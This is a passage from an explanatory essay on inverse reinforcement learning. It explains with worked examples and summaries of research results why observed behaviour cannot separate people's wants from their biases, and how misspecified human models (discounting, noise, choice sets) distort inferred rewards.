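| Boltzmann, $\beta = -1$, which favours the worse option | Fast better by 0.85; the delay adds 0.5 to the scenic road | 70% | 59% | Fast |
| A fixed habit for each situation | Zero everywhere | 70% | 59% | Neither |

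In the second row, the commuter prefers the fast road and enjoys delays but tends to choose whatever they like less, so the two reversals cancel. In the third row, the commuter wants nothing, and the planner is a list of what they do. Neither roadworks nor any other new situation would help to tell the three explanations apart, because each planner can include a response to it.

This ambiguity matters when a machine acts on the reward it infers. The machine's regret is the difference between the best achievable return and the return it gets. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that a machine with no information about the reward cannot guarantee a regret below half the worst possible. Suppose an app picks one of two roads for a commuter, and each road is worth between −1 and 1. The worst regret is 2, when the app picks a road worth −1 over one worth 1. Tossing a coin limits the expected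 regret to 1, and no other rule can guarantee less. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the same limit applies to an observer who assumes nothing about the planner, however much behaviour it has seen.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

The second and third explanations of the commuter are contrived and implausible. One might rule them out by preferring simpler explanations, as scientists often do when theories fit the evidence equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea using Kolmogorov complexity, the length $K$ of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

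Their argument begins with a lower limit. Anyone who has a planner and a reward can compute the policy by applying one to the other, which takes only a short extra instruction. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. But a program for the policy also needs only a few more lines to become a program for the third kind of pair, in which the planner ignores a zero reward. So

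$$K(\text{habit planner}, 0) \;\le\; K(\pi) + c_1 \;\le\; K(p,R) + c_1 + c_2$$

for every pair $(p,R)$ that fits, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the lengths of the extra instructions. The pair that attributes no wants to the person is about as simple as any explanation can be.

The same holds for a pair in which the person is perfectly rational and wants to do whatever they do. The reward is 1 for the action the person takes in each situation and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the largest immediate reward. Under this pair nobody ever makes a mistake, so someone who misses a train must have wanted to miss it.

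The second kind of pair is no easier to exclude. Adding only two minus signs to a program for any planner and reward turns it into a program for their opposites. So if the true explanation fits the behaviour, another with the opposite reward and nearly the same complexity fits it too.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible explanation of human behaviour is more complex than these degenerate ones, because it has to contain judgements that the policy doesn't. For example, experimenters have found that irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, change what people will pay for goods, and that the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation has to separate how much of each price is bias and how much is taste. People from different cultures make such judgements differently, and one person's answers can depend on the order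 of the questions. If they are right, a preference for simplicity favours the wrong explanations. They support this conjecture with examples but don't prove it. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on it, because even if the sensible explanation were as simple as any other, its opposite would be just as simple.

The argument depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the correct pair has the code "0" and every other pair has a very long code, but the designer would need to know the answer first. Armstrong and Mindermann require only that the language can express a few basic operations briefly, such as negation and finding a maximum. They also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time doesn't remove the problem, since the habit planner is as quick as the policy. Penalising only a complex reward favours the zero reward, and penalising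 only a complex planner favours the explanation that the person wants whatever they do. Requiring planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude these pairs, but not a combination that uses one of them in half of all situations and another in the rest.

### How wrong can the human model be?

In practice, observers neither know the human model exactly nor start from nothing. They assume something like Boltzmann rationality and hope it is close enough. Skalse and Abate work out which errors are tolerable when the observer has unlimited data:

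| What the observer assumes | Errors it tolerates if it only needs the right optimal policy | Errors it tolerates if it needs the right ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choices | None | It can't learn the ranking even if the assumption is true |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any person who chooses the best action most often in every state | A wrong $\beta$ |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |

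The middle row is partly good news. The kinds of noise that fitted the commuter at the start led to different numbers, but under all of them the scenic road had the higher reward, and this theorem extends that agreement to sequences of choices. A wrong $\beta$ only rescales the inferred reward, though the scale still matters when someone compares the reward with minutes of delay. The theorem doesn't cover a $\beta$ that varies from one situation to another, as it would if the commuter were sleepy at one junction and alert at the next. The tolerance for different kinds of noise also doesn't extend to a person who usually makes the wrong choice in some situation, which is the case where wants and mistakes most need separating.

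No standard model tolerates any error in $\gamma$ or in the transition probabilities. Suppose a commuter with $\gamma = 0.90$ is indifferent between the two routes because every leg is worth 0, and the observer assumes $\gamma = 0.91$. To the observer, a reward of 91 for the first river leg and −100 for the second fits perfectly, because $91 - 0.91 \times 100 = 0$. With the commuter's real $\gamma$, that reward would make the river route better by 1, and the commuter would take it on 73% of mornings instead of 50%.

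*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a nearly correct $\gamma$ does not guarantee even a nearly correct ranking of policies, although Skalse and Abate had expected in 2022 that it would. They measured the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 (the same ranking of all policies) to 1. However small the error in $\gamma$ or the transition probabilities, the inferred reward can be at least 0.5 away from the true one, provided the person's actions make some difference. Small errors in the observed policy can have a similar effect. For example, no realistic amount of data would distinguish a commuter who takes the scenic road on 50.1% of mornings, and so prefers it, from one who takes it on 49.9% and prefers the fast road.

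These are worst cases, and some are less alarming than they sound. If the app picks the wrong road for the commuter at 50.1%, the loss is only 0.004 (with $\beta = 1$), but this counts as a complete reversal under a distance that ignores the size of rewards. The example with $\gamma$ needed rewards of around 100 that almost cancelled, and an observer who considered such rewards implausible would not infer them. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible rewards, though the restricted set must still contain the true one. They conclude that people should use IRL cautiously and examine the rewards it produces.

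### The unused gym membership

The discount factor causes a deeper problem if people don't discount according to $\gamma^t$. Behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting fits people better. It weights a reward $t$ steps away by $1/(1+kt)$, which falls steeply at first and then flattens out. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates the consequences with the example of joining a gym. Buying a membership is worth −1, exercising at the next step −16, and the benefits a step later 30. Going home is worth 0 at any point.

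With $k = 1$, the whole plan is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$ at the start, so it is better than going home. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, and going home is better. Three people with this same reward can therefore behave differently. A person who sticks to the original plan buys the membership and exercises. A naive person, who doesn't foresee the change of mind, buys the membership and goes home. A sophisticated person foresees the change and never buys the membership.

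Suppose the observer knows that the person is naive, discounts hyperbolically and makes Boltzmann-style errors with $\beta = 1$. These two rewards then lead to exactly the same behaviour:

| | Buying | Exercising | Benefits | Chance of buying | Chance of then going home | Best plan with $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | −1 | −16 | 30 | 73% | 73% | Buy and exercise |
| Second person | 1 | −1 | 0 | 73% | 73% | Buy and go home |

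Suppose two people each buy a gym membership and then go home without exercising. The first wants to be fit but is put off by the effort, while the second likes having a membership and gets nothing from exercise. A machine that helped people follow their long-term interests, by planning with ordinary exponential discounting, should encourage the first to exercise and leave the second alone. Even with the correct human model, it can't tell from this behaviour which person it is helping. An observer that wrongly assumed people discount exponentially would not even consider the first person, because it could explain buying and then going home only by concluding that buying is rewarding in itself.

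Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. They assume that the observer knows the discount function behind the behaviour. The behaviour then narrows the reward down to a set related by a modified form of potential shaping. In nearly every environment, that set is too wide to determine the best policy for an exponential discounter, unless exponential discounting gives the next step the same weight as the known discount function. With $k = 1$ that means $\gamma = 0.5$, and even then the set is too wide in some environments because the weights differ at later steps. The results apply to tasks that end after a limited number of steps, and Skalse and Abate leave the effects of getting the discount function wrong to future work.

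### Observing the person in more situations

Skalse and Abate report that in 2021 Cao, Cohen and Szpruch studied how combining several environments reduces the ambiguity. For example, if the commuter takes the river route on 60% of mornings during the diversion, the first leg must be worth 0.40. The whole route is worth 0.85, so the second leg must be worth 0.50. A different discount factor would also work. A 66% share with $\gamma = 0.5$ gives a second equation, and the two equations have only one solution.

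The two gym-goers would also respond differently to a new offer, such as a contract that committed the buyer to exercising. The contract would be worth 1 to the first person and 0.5 to the second, so 73% of people like the first would sign, compared with 62% of people like the second.

Both calculations assume that the observer knows the planner, and that the planner and the reward stay the same across situations. The discount factor is also hard to vary, because people can't change their patience on request. An experimenter could imitate a change by adding a known chance that the task ends at each step, but only if participants responded to that chance as the model assumes.

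Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that observing optimal behaviour under every possible set of transition probabilities removes the ambiguity that comes from the environment, so the reward is known except for its scale and an added constant. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but it doesn't answer their objection, because their observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Observing the person in more environments therefore can't separate wants from mistakes.

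### Keeping every reward that fits

An observer can also return every reward that fits the behaviour instead of picking one. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this for several imperfect people who share the same reward. Each person has a declared bound $\varepsilon$ on how far their average reward falls short of the best possible, and the method keeps every reward under which each person stays within their bound. It doesn't assume a formula for how each person errs.

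To fix the scale, it requires that the rewards are not negative and add up to 1. If the only two rewards are those of the commuter's roads, the scenic road's advantage must lie between −1 and 1, and the 70–30 habit narrows it down as follows:

| Declared bound $\varepsilon$ | Possible advantage of the scenic road |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | −0.04 to 0.10 |
| 0.1 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| 0.3 | −0.43 to 1 |
| 0.7 | −1 to 1 |

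Suppose the commuter's bound is 0.1. The commuter's partner has the same tastes, takes the scenic road on 95% of mornings, and has a bound of 0.02. Rewards that satisfy both bounds give the scenic road an advantage between −0.02 and 0.33. Kim and colleagues prove that adding a person never enlarges the set of such rewards, and they give conditions under which it shrinks. They also prove that the set can come close to the one an optimal person would reveal, even if nobody in the data is nearly optimal.

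But the bounds can't be worked out from behaviour alone, because computing the shortfall requires knowing the reward. If the scenic road's true advantage is 0.5, the commuter falls short by 0.15 on average, so a declared bound of 0.1 excludes the true reward. A very cautious bound of 0.7 excludes nothing. The guarantee without a near-optimal person is especially demanding, because it requires both declared bounds that are almost exactly right and behaviour that is varied enough.

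The set also always includes a reward that is the same everywhere, so the researchers need further rules to choose a useful reward. The method's advantage is that the observer can see how much remains undecided. With a bound of 0.1, for instance, the commuter's behaviour alone doesn't establish that the scenic road is better.

### Assumptions from outside the data

People constantly judge what others want and what mistakes others make, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions because they concern what counts as approximately rational behaviour and which rewards are likely.

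If the observer assumes only that the commuter is more likely to choose the better road than the worse one, this weak assumption rules out both the reversed planner and the indifferent one, so the scenic road must be better. But it doesn't show how much better, or whether the three fast-road mornings were mistakes. The assumption would also be wrong for the first gym-goer, who usually skips the exercise that would serve them better in the long run.

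More detailed assumptions can come from psychology. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, assume that people plan a limited number of steps ahead, and that the number depends on the situation. They fitted an adversarial IRL model with this planner to 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. In held-out episodes, it predicted 64.7% of actions in the crossing task, compared with 54.9% for a standard adversarial model, and 71.8% in the overtaking task, compared with 62.9%. The inferred planning depth correlated with self-reported anxiety and motor impulsivity.

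Better predictions support the planner and reward only as a pair, because reversing the signs of both would predict every action equally well. In this study the inferred reward was consistent with the one from the standard model, so the improvement seems to come mainly from the planner. The researchers also removed the usual potential-shaping term from their model, which settles the ambiguity from shaping by assumption. The questionnaires are more helpful because they provide evidence about the planner that doesn't come from choices in the task, although a correlation with anxiety doesn't measure how many steps ahead someone plans.

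Evidence about how a person reaches a decision could help in the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a strong hand against Bob and calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out that her cards probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have concluded from his confidence that his cards are better. The call is consistent with both rewards, even though they are exact opposites. An observer who could see that Alice's decision depended on the odds and not on Bob's manner would know that she wanted the money. With a person, this requires knowing what the processes in their brain represent, which is itself a hard problem.

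Asking Alice would be easier, but her answer is also behaviour, so the observer needs another assumption about how what she says relates to what she wants.

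## How badly do human inconsistencies distort an inferred reward?

Behaviour alone can't separate what people want from their mistakes, so every observer relies on a model of human behaviour that is wrong to some degree. The effect on the inferred reward depends on the kind of inconsistency. Random slips mostly change how strong a preference seems, but a consistent bias can reverse the inferred preference.

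### A snack now or a meal later

Suppose someone is walking to a restaurant where a meal is worth 10 to them. Two minutes before the restaurant, they pass a stand that sells a snack worth 5, and they have room for only one. Like the gym-goers, they discount hyperbolically, dividing each value by 1 plus the delay in minutes. At the stand, the snack is worth 5 and the meal $10/3$, or 3.33, so they take the snack. Three minutes before the stand, the snack is worth $5/4$, or 1.25, and the meal $10/6$, or 1.67, so if they had to order then, they would order the meal.

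The table compares this person with two people who discount exponentially:

| Minutes to the stand | Hyperbolic: snack | Hyperbolic: meal | $\gamma = 0.9$: snack | $\gamma = 0.9$: meal | $\gamma = 0.6$: snack | $\gamma = 0.6$: meal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 3.65 | 5.90 | 1.08 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 4.50 | 7.29 | 3.00 | 2.16 |
| 0 | 5.00 | 3.33 | 5.00 | 8.10 | 5.00 | 3.60 |

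No other $\gamma$ would produce the switch either. If the stand is $d$ minutes away, the meal's value divided by the snack's is

$$\frac{10\,\gamma^{d+2}}{5\,\gamma^{d}} = 2\gamma^2,$$

and $d$ cancels out. Someone with $\gamma$ above 0.71 prefers the meal at every distance, and someone with a lower $\gamma$ always prefers the snack.

A standard observer can therefore explain the switch in two ways. The first is to treat it as noise. Suppose the person always orders the meal in advance and always takes the snack at the stand, and the observer assumes Boltzmann choices with $\gamma = 0.9$. Even with the best-fitting values for the snack and the meal, the observer gives the person a 59% chance of choosing the snack at the stand and a 44% chance of choosing the meal three minutes earlier. It models two perfectly predictable choices as nearly random, and infers that the person hardly cares which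 food they get.

Or the observer can invent a reward, as happened with the unused gym membership. It might conclude that the person prefers snacks but enjoys ordering meals in advance.

### Inferring the temptation as well as the taste

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, proposed inferring the bias and the reward together. Their observer considers many possible people, each with their own reward, beliefs about the world, discount rate $k$ and level of noise. Each person either doesn't discount, or discounts and is naive or sophisticated in the same sense as the gym-goers. The observer then applies Bayes' rule to all these possibilities at once.

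Leaving out uncertainty about the world, the value of an action to someone planning $d$ steps ahead is

$$Q_d(s,a) = \frac{r(s,a)}{1+kd} + \mathbb{E}\big[Q_{d+1}(s',a')\big],$$

where $a'$ is the action they expect to take next. A naive person predicts $a'$ with the delay still counted from now, and a sophisticated person predicts it with the delay restarted from zero. Both act on $d = 0$ when the moment comes.

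In one example, a woman sets off along the shortest path to a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop just before she gets there. An identical doughnut shop was closer to where she started. If she had simply wanted doughnuts, she would have gone to the nearer shop, and if she had simply wanted the café, she would have kept walking. The program infers that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, because she set off towards it, but not by enough to resist them.

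The method can also infer a preference for the option a person chose less often. Over three trips, one person chose a doughnut shop twice and the café once, yet the program gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café. That is only slightly better than even, though it rises if the observer initially assumes that very erratic behaviour is unlikely. A version that did not model time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise.

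Evans and colleagues checked whether such inferences are sensible by asking people to make them. In their first experiment, 120 participants saw two trips that suggested a preference for the café, followed by a third. For one group, the third trip was the one that ended in the second doughnut shop. For the other, the walker took a longer route to the café that avoided the shop. Participants rated several explanations from 1 to 3. The first group gave its highest ratings to giving in to temptation and the second to avoiding it, ahead of explanations such as a wish for variety or a liking for long walks.

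So people's explanations of the behaviour are much like the program's. This is evidence about how people interpret others, but the walkers were invented, so they had no true preferences to compare the answers with. The researchers assumed that people judge others' preferences well in simple, familiar situations. That may be true, but if people share a mistaken idea of what others want, a program that gives the same answers is wrong too.

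An observer that ignores hyperbolic discounting can be confidently wrong for days. Steinhardt and Evans (2017) describe someone with nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Doing the work has a reward of −1 on any day, and finishing later is very slightly worse. A rational person would therefore do it on the first day or not at all, but this person waits until the last day. After six days of waiting, an observer that allows only for random noise is very confident that the finished paper is worth less than 1 to them. When they finally finish it, the estimate returns to roughly where it started, because the observer now attributes their behaviour on all nine days to noise. An observer that allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that the person doesn't care about the paper.

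The timing of the error matters in a loop, because a scheduling assistant that used the first observer might remove the paper from the person's calendar on day six.

False beliefs cause similar errors. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer that assumes they knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk. Steinhardt and Evans also mention someone who keeps forgetting their passwords. An observer might infer that this person enjoys resetting them. Evans and colleagues' program can represent a belief that a shop is open. But forgetting one string of characters and not another is much harder to model, and no list of biases is likely to be complete.

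### Why a bias can help the observer

To measure how far an inferred reward is from the true one, researchers need to know the true one. They can't observe a real person's reward directly, and the person's own report of it may suffer from the same biases as their behaviour. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) therefore simulated people with known rewards and a range of biases, including short-sightedness, optimism, loss aversion and the belief that they controlled random events.

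When the observer knew the bias, it often made rewards easier to infer, though the researchers had expected it to make them harder. The walk to the restaurant shows how this can happen. Suppose the observer knows that the snack is worth 5 but not whether the meal is worth 10 or 20. At the stand, an exponential discounter with $\gamma = 0.9$ values the meal at 8.1 or 16.2 and walks past either way, so the observer learns nothing. The hyperbolic discounter values it at 3.33 or 6.67, so they stop if the meal is worth 10 and walk on if it is worth 20. An observer who knows how they discount can tell which it is from a single walk.

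Chan and colleagues tested this in 20 randomly generated environments, each with 10 states and 64 possible rewards. They scored the observer by its log loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gives to the true reward, so lower is better. With 30 observed actions, every type of bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the reward was easier to infer than from a perfectly rational person. Fairly strong optimism helped most.

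They also simulated a driver who merges into traffic and has one of four possible rewards, which differ in how much the driver values speed. The driver plans 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead:

| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Typical probability given to the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

With four possible rewards, 25% is where the observer started, so it learned almost nothing from the most far-sighted driver, who merged the same way under all four. The short-sighted drivers drove worse but were more informative, because they went off the road to overtake if they valued speed enough and merged otherwise.

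All of this depends on the observer having the right model. In the walk example, suppose the observer thinks the meal is equally likely to be worth 10 or 4 but wrongly assumes Boltzmann choices with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\beta = 1$. The meal is worth 10, and the hyperbolic discounter stops for a snack. Under the observer's model, stopping has a probability of 0.04 if the meal is worth 10 and 0.85 if it is worth 4. The observer's belief in the true value therefore falls from 50% to 5%, which is worse than if it had ignored the person, and a second stop would reduce it to about 0.3%.

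Chan and colleagues found the same thing in their simulations. An observer that assumed Boltzmann choices when the person had some other bias could have a worse log loss than if it had made no inference at all. The harm from using the wrong model was much larger than the differences between biases. But an approximate model often did well enough. In many cases, an observer that knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than the Boltzmann observer. Even a model with the wrong kind of short-sightedness beat one with none.

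These results all come from simulated people with one bias each, whereas a real person has several. A bias also helps with inferring the reward only if the learner has a precise model of it. The researchers suggest training people to act short-sightedly when demonstrating tasks to a robot, but say this would need studies with real users. It might work for a kitchen robot, but would presumably be too dangerous if it meant driving off the road.

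### How far can a slightly wrong model lead?

Knowing the type of bias may be enough to beat a Boltzmann model, but this leaves open how accurate a human model has to be. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, looked for a general relationship between error in the human model and error in the inferred reward. They measured error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the person's actions, of the logarithm of the ratio of true to assumed probability. It is zero when the model is exactly right.

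When actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model and the observer can still get their reward badly wrong. In the worst case, the squared error is more than half the largest squared distance between any two rewards the observer considers. Hong and colleagues construct such a person by changing the person's probabilities only around the actions in the recording. Suppose the recording contains a steering angle of 12.34 degrees. The constructed person strongly favours angles in a tiny interval around 12.34, but only if they hold one particular reward. The interval is so narrow that their overall behaviour barely differs from the model. The observer doesn't account for this quirk, so it attributes the angle to a different reward.

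Few real drivers have a quirk at exactly the angle that someone happened to record. Hong and colleagues therefore added an assumption that excludes such cases, called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising one part of the reward makes an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. They also assume that unlimited data would identify the reward. Then

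$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi\big)\Big],$$

where $\theta^*$ is the true reward, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one, $\pi^*$ the person's behaviour and $\tilde\pi$ the behaviour that the model predicts for the true reward. The constant $c$ says how sharply the probabilities respond to the reward.

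For the commuter, suppose the scenic road is better by 0.85. A Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ then predicts that the commuter takes it on 70% of mornings, but the commuter actually takes it on 75%. The divergence is 0.006. If the observer considers only advantages between $-2$ and 2, $c$ is 0.105, and the formula limits the error to 0.34. After enough mornings, the observer would infer an advantage of 1.10, an error of 0.25, so the limit is fairly tight. If the observer instead considers advantages between $-5$ and 5, $c$ falls to 0.0066 and the limit rises to 1.4, which is too loose to be very useful.

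Hong and colleagues also apply the bound to particular biases. If the observer assumes the wrong discount factor, the divergence is at most proportional to the error in $\gamma$. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's finding that an error in $\gamma$, however small, can lead to a badly wrong ranking of policies, because Hong and colleagues assume away the ambiguity that causes much of that trouble. The constant of proportionality is also large. With two actions, rewards between $-1$ and 1, and an observer who assumes 0.91 when the truth is 0.90, the formula only guarantees a divergence below 4.4, compared with 0.006 for the commuter above.

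The extra assumption can also fail for ordinary people. Suppose a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter starts three minutes from the snack stand. The short road to the restaurant passes the stand and takes five minutes, and a detour that avoids it takes seven. If the meal is worth less than 10, they take the short road and have the snack. If it is worth between 10 and 15, they know they would give in at the stand, so they take the detour. Above 15, they can resist the snack, so they take the short road again. As the meal gets better, they become less likely to take the short road and then more likely, which the assumption rules out. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that simple counterexamples exist, but many natural biases caused no such problem in their experiments.

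They also tested the idea with 10 people who played Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer where the pad was. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players' pooled recordings, then gave the observer a series of human models ranging from a near-perfect player to this imitation. The error in the inferred position fell smoothly as the model got closer to the imitation. This is encouraging, and unlike most of the evidence it starts from real human mistakes. But the observer had to infer only one number, and the players' goal was known because the game had set it.

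### Options the person never considered

A person can also choose well, but from fewer options than the observer thinks they had. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) describe a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger bag beside it. If a robot assumes the shopper saw both bags, it infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

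This is hard to correct with more data. Suppose the robot assumes $\beta = 1$ and starts with even odds on whether the flashy bag or the plain one is better by 0.85. If the shopper overlooks the plain bag every week, ten purchases move the robot's odds to about 4,800 to 1 in favour of the flashy one, when they should still be even.

Freedman and colleagues simulated people who demonstrated routes across grids that contained patches of lava. The simulated person picked the best route from their own set of options, and the robot interpreted it using a different set. Regret here is how much worse the robot did than it would have done if it had known the person's real options. For each kind of error, the researchers averaged over 24 cases:

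| Was the best route available to the person? | The robot's mistake about the options | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some real ones | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds some the person didn't have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds some the person didn't have | 0.228 |
| No | Both | 2.059 |

A negative number means the mistake happened to help by making the robot more confident in something true. The first two rows cancel exactly because swapping the person's options with the robot's turns a case of one kind into a case of the other.

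The last row is much worse because the person's choice can then be the worst option in the robot's set. Suppose someone can choose only between two long routes full of lava, and takes the slightly better one. The robot wrongly assumes that the alternatives were several short, safe routes, so it infers that the person prefers long routes through lava. The average also hides a lot of variation. Most mistakes did no harm, and the median regret was zero for every kind of error, but a few were disastrous, with regret as high as 24.7.

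Those options were random, which the researchers say is unrealistic. They also tried one plausible human bias. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people tend to think a goal is where one finishes, while the robot treated the goal as one feature among several. The best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal. This small misunderstanding led to a regret of 0.666. Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming too many options, since leaving out real ones contributes to the worst case. But assuming too many can also cause errors, as in the peanuts example, where the robot included an option the shopper hadn't seen.

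### Estimating how reliable someone is

A designer who can't list a person's biases can still estimate how reliable the person is and discount their choices accordingly. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* takes this approach. The researchers gave the person four known rewards to pursue, collected five demonstrations or answers for each, and estimated reliability as the $\beta$ that made these responses most probable. They then used that $\beta$ to infer an unknown reward from five more responses.

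An example shows why the study warns against setting $\beta$ too high. Suppose the scenic road is better by 0.85, and the commuter takes the fast road once by mistake. Under the true reward, the probability of that choice is 0.30 if the observer assumes $\beta = 1$, 0.014 if it assumes 5, and 0.0002 if it assumes 10. An observer that expects near-perfect choices therefore almost rules out the true reward after one mistake. Setting $\beta$ too low does less harm. If the person in fact chooses perfectly, the true reward still fits as well as any other, and the observer is only less sure of it than it could be.

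Fitting $\beta$ also helped with some biases that it doesn't describe. It gave better results than leaving $\beta$ at 1 when the simulated people were short-sighted or cared mainly about the best moment of an experience, but not when they were optimistic. In many cases, a correct model of the bias still did much better than a fitted $\beta$. With a low $\beta$, the observer trusts the person less but still can't tell which way they err.

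The best thing to ask also depends on $\beta$. Demonstrations look more informative than comparisons, since a demonstration is a choice among every possible path and a comparison is a choice between two. The study found that this holds only for reliable people. Suppose there are 100 paths and four possible rewards. Each reward gives 1 to a different one of four paths and 0 to all the others, so 96 of the paths are useless under any reward. The information that one response gives about the reward is:

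| Reliability | One demonstration | One comparison of two of the four useful paths |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 0.01 bits | 0.08 bits |
| $\beta = 10$ | 1.99 bits | 0.50 bits |

At $\beta = 10$, a demonstration provides almost all of the two bits needed to identify one of four rewards. At $\beta = 1$, the person demonstrates one of the 96 useless paths about 94% of the time, and the observer learns nothing from it. A comparison avoids this by leaving those paths out of the options. So starting with demonstrations and fine-tuning with comparisons later, as the experiments in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* suggested, isn't always right.

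The researchers tested their method on seven people, who navigated a grid with slippery controls. The controls made demonstrations difficult, but people answered comparisons almost perfectly. Fitting $\beta$ separately for each type of feedback improved what the robot learned from demonstrations and made no difference for comparisons. It helped most when the robot could choose what to ask for. The study was small, and the researchers made demonstrations hard on purpose. Calibration also requires people to pursue an assigned reward as carefully as they pursue their own. That seems reasonable for moving a marker round a grid, but not for something like resisting a snack.

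### Can an observer learn the bias?

Instead of assuming a particular bias, an observer could try to learn it by watching the same person in several tasks. Suppose the observer knows that the walker discounts by $1/(1+kd)$ but knows neither $k$ nor the value of the meal. It sees that their preference switches from the meal to the snack one minute before the stand. Many combinations fit. A second walk, on which the restaurant is four minutes beyond the stand instead of two, tells them apart:

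| Discount rate $k$ | Value of the meal | Switch on the first walk | Switch on the second walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 1 minute before the stand | 4 minutes before |
| 1 | 10 | 1 minute before | 3 minutes before |
| 2 | 11.7 | 1 minute before | 2.5 minutes before |

This works because the observer already knows the shape of the discount curve, and knows that $k$ is the same on both walks and that the snack is worth 5. If the bias could take any form, the impossibility results would apply and no number of walks would help.

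In 2019, Shah and colleagues proposed learning a person's biases from demonstrations in similar tasks, without naming the biases beforehand. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah's team concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. Chan and colleagues report that the method improved very little on a Boltzmann model, and that Shah's team blamed this on their neural network, which planned less reliably than an exact method would. So the small improvement doesn't show that biases have little effect. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, describe the results as mixed. They argue that human models should vary with the person and the context, and that researchers will need help from psychology and other fields to build them. They also point out that even a benchmark designed to simulate irrational feedback was not based on human data.

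A compromise is to take the general form of the bias from psychology and learn the details from behaviour. Kim and colleagues did this in their study of how far ahead pedestrians and drivers plan. They trained one policy for each planning depth, all with the same reward. Each policy adds up the reward over its own number of steps and uses a learned estimate for anything later. A second network sets the weight of each depth in each situation.

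The researchers also tested simpler versions, which show where the improvement came from. The table gives the share of actions predicted correctly in episodes that the programs had not trained on:

| How the program predicts | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL, which plans over the whole future | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One planning depth throughout | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| A mixture of depths, fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
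| A mixture of depths that varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Copying people's actions, with no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

For the pedestrians, the version with a single limited depth achieved more than half of the gain over standard IRL. All three limited-depth versions also drop the shaping term, so the limit may not account for all of that gain. For the drivers, most of the gain came from letting the depth vary.

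The questionnaire results are weaker than they first appear. More anxious pedestrians had less variable planning depths, with a correlation of −0.30, but this fell to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for task performance. More impulsive drivers planned further ahead near another vehicle, relative to the rest of the time. Among pedestrians the relationship was reversed and wasn't significant. Kim and colleagues suggest that impulsive people change their planning depth more in both tasks, in whichever direction the task requires. That is possible, but the driving measure also varied a lot when they retrained the program on the same data.

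### Why better prediction doesn't mean a truer reward

The program in the last row of that table predicts actions most accurately, but it contains no reward. Accurate predictions of people's actions are therefore not enough to show that an inferred reward captures what they want.

The rewards also changed little. Across situations, the new method's reward had an average correlation with the standard IRL reward of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Two runs of the new method on the same data gave rewards with correlations of about 0.80 and 0.87. Switching methods therefore changed the reward only slightly more than rerunning the new one did, even though accuracy rose by about 10 and 9 percentage points. The extra accuracy gives little reason to think the new reward is closer to the truth.

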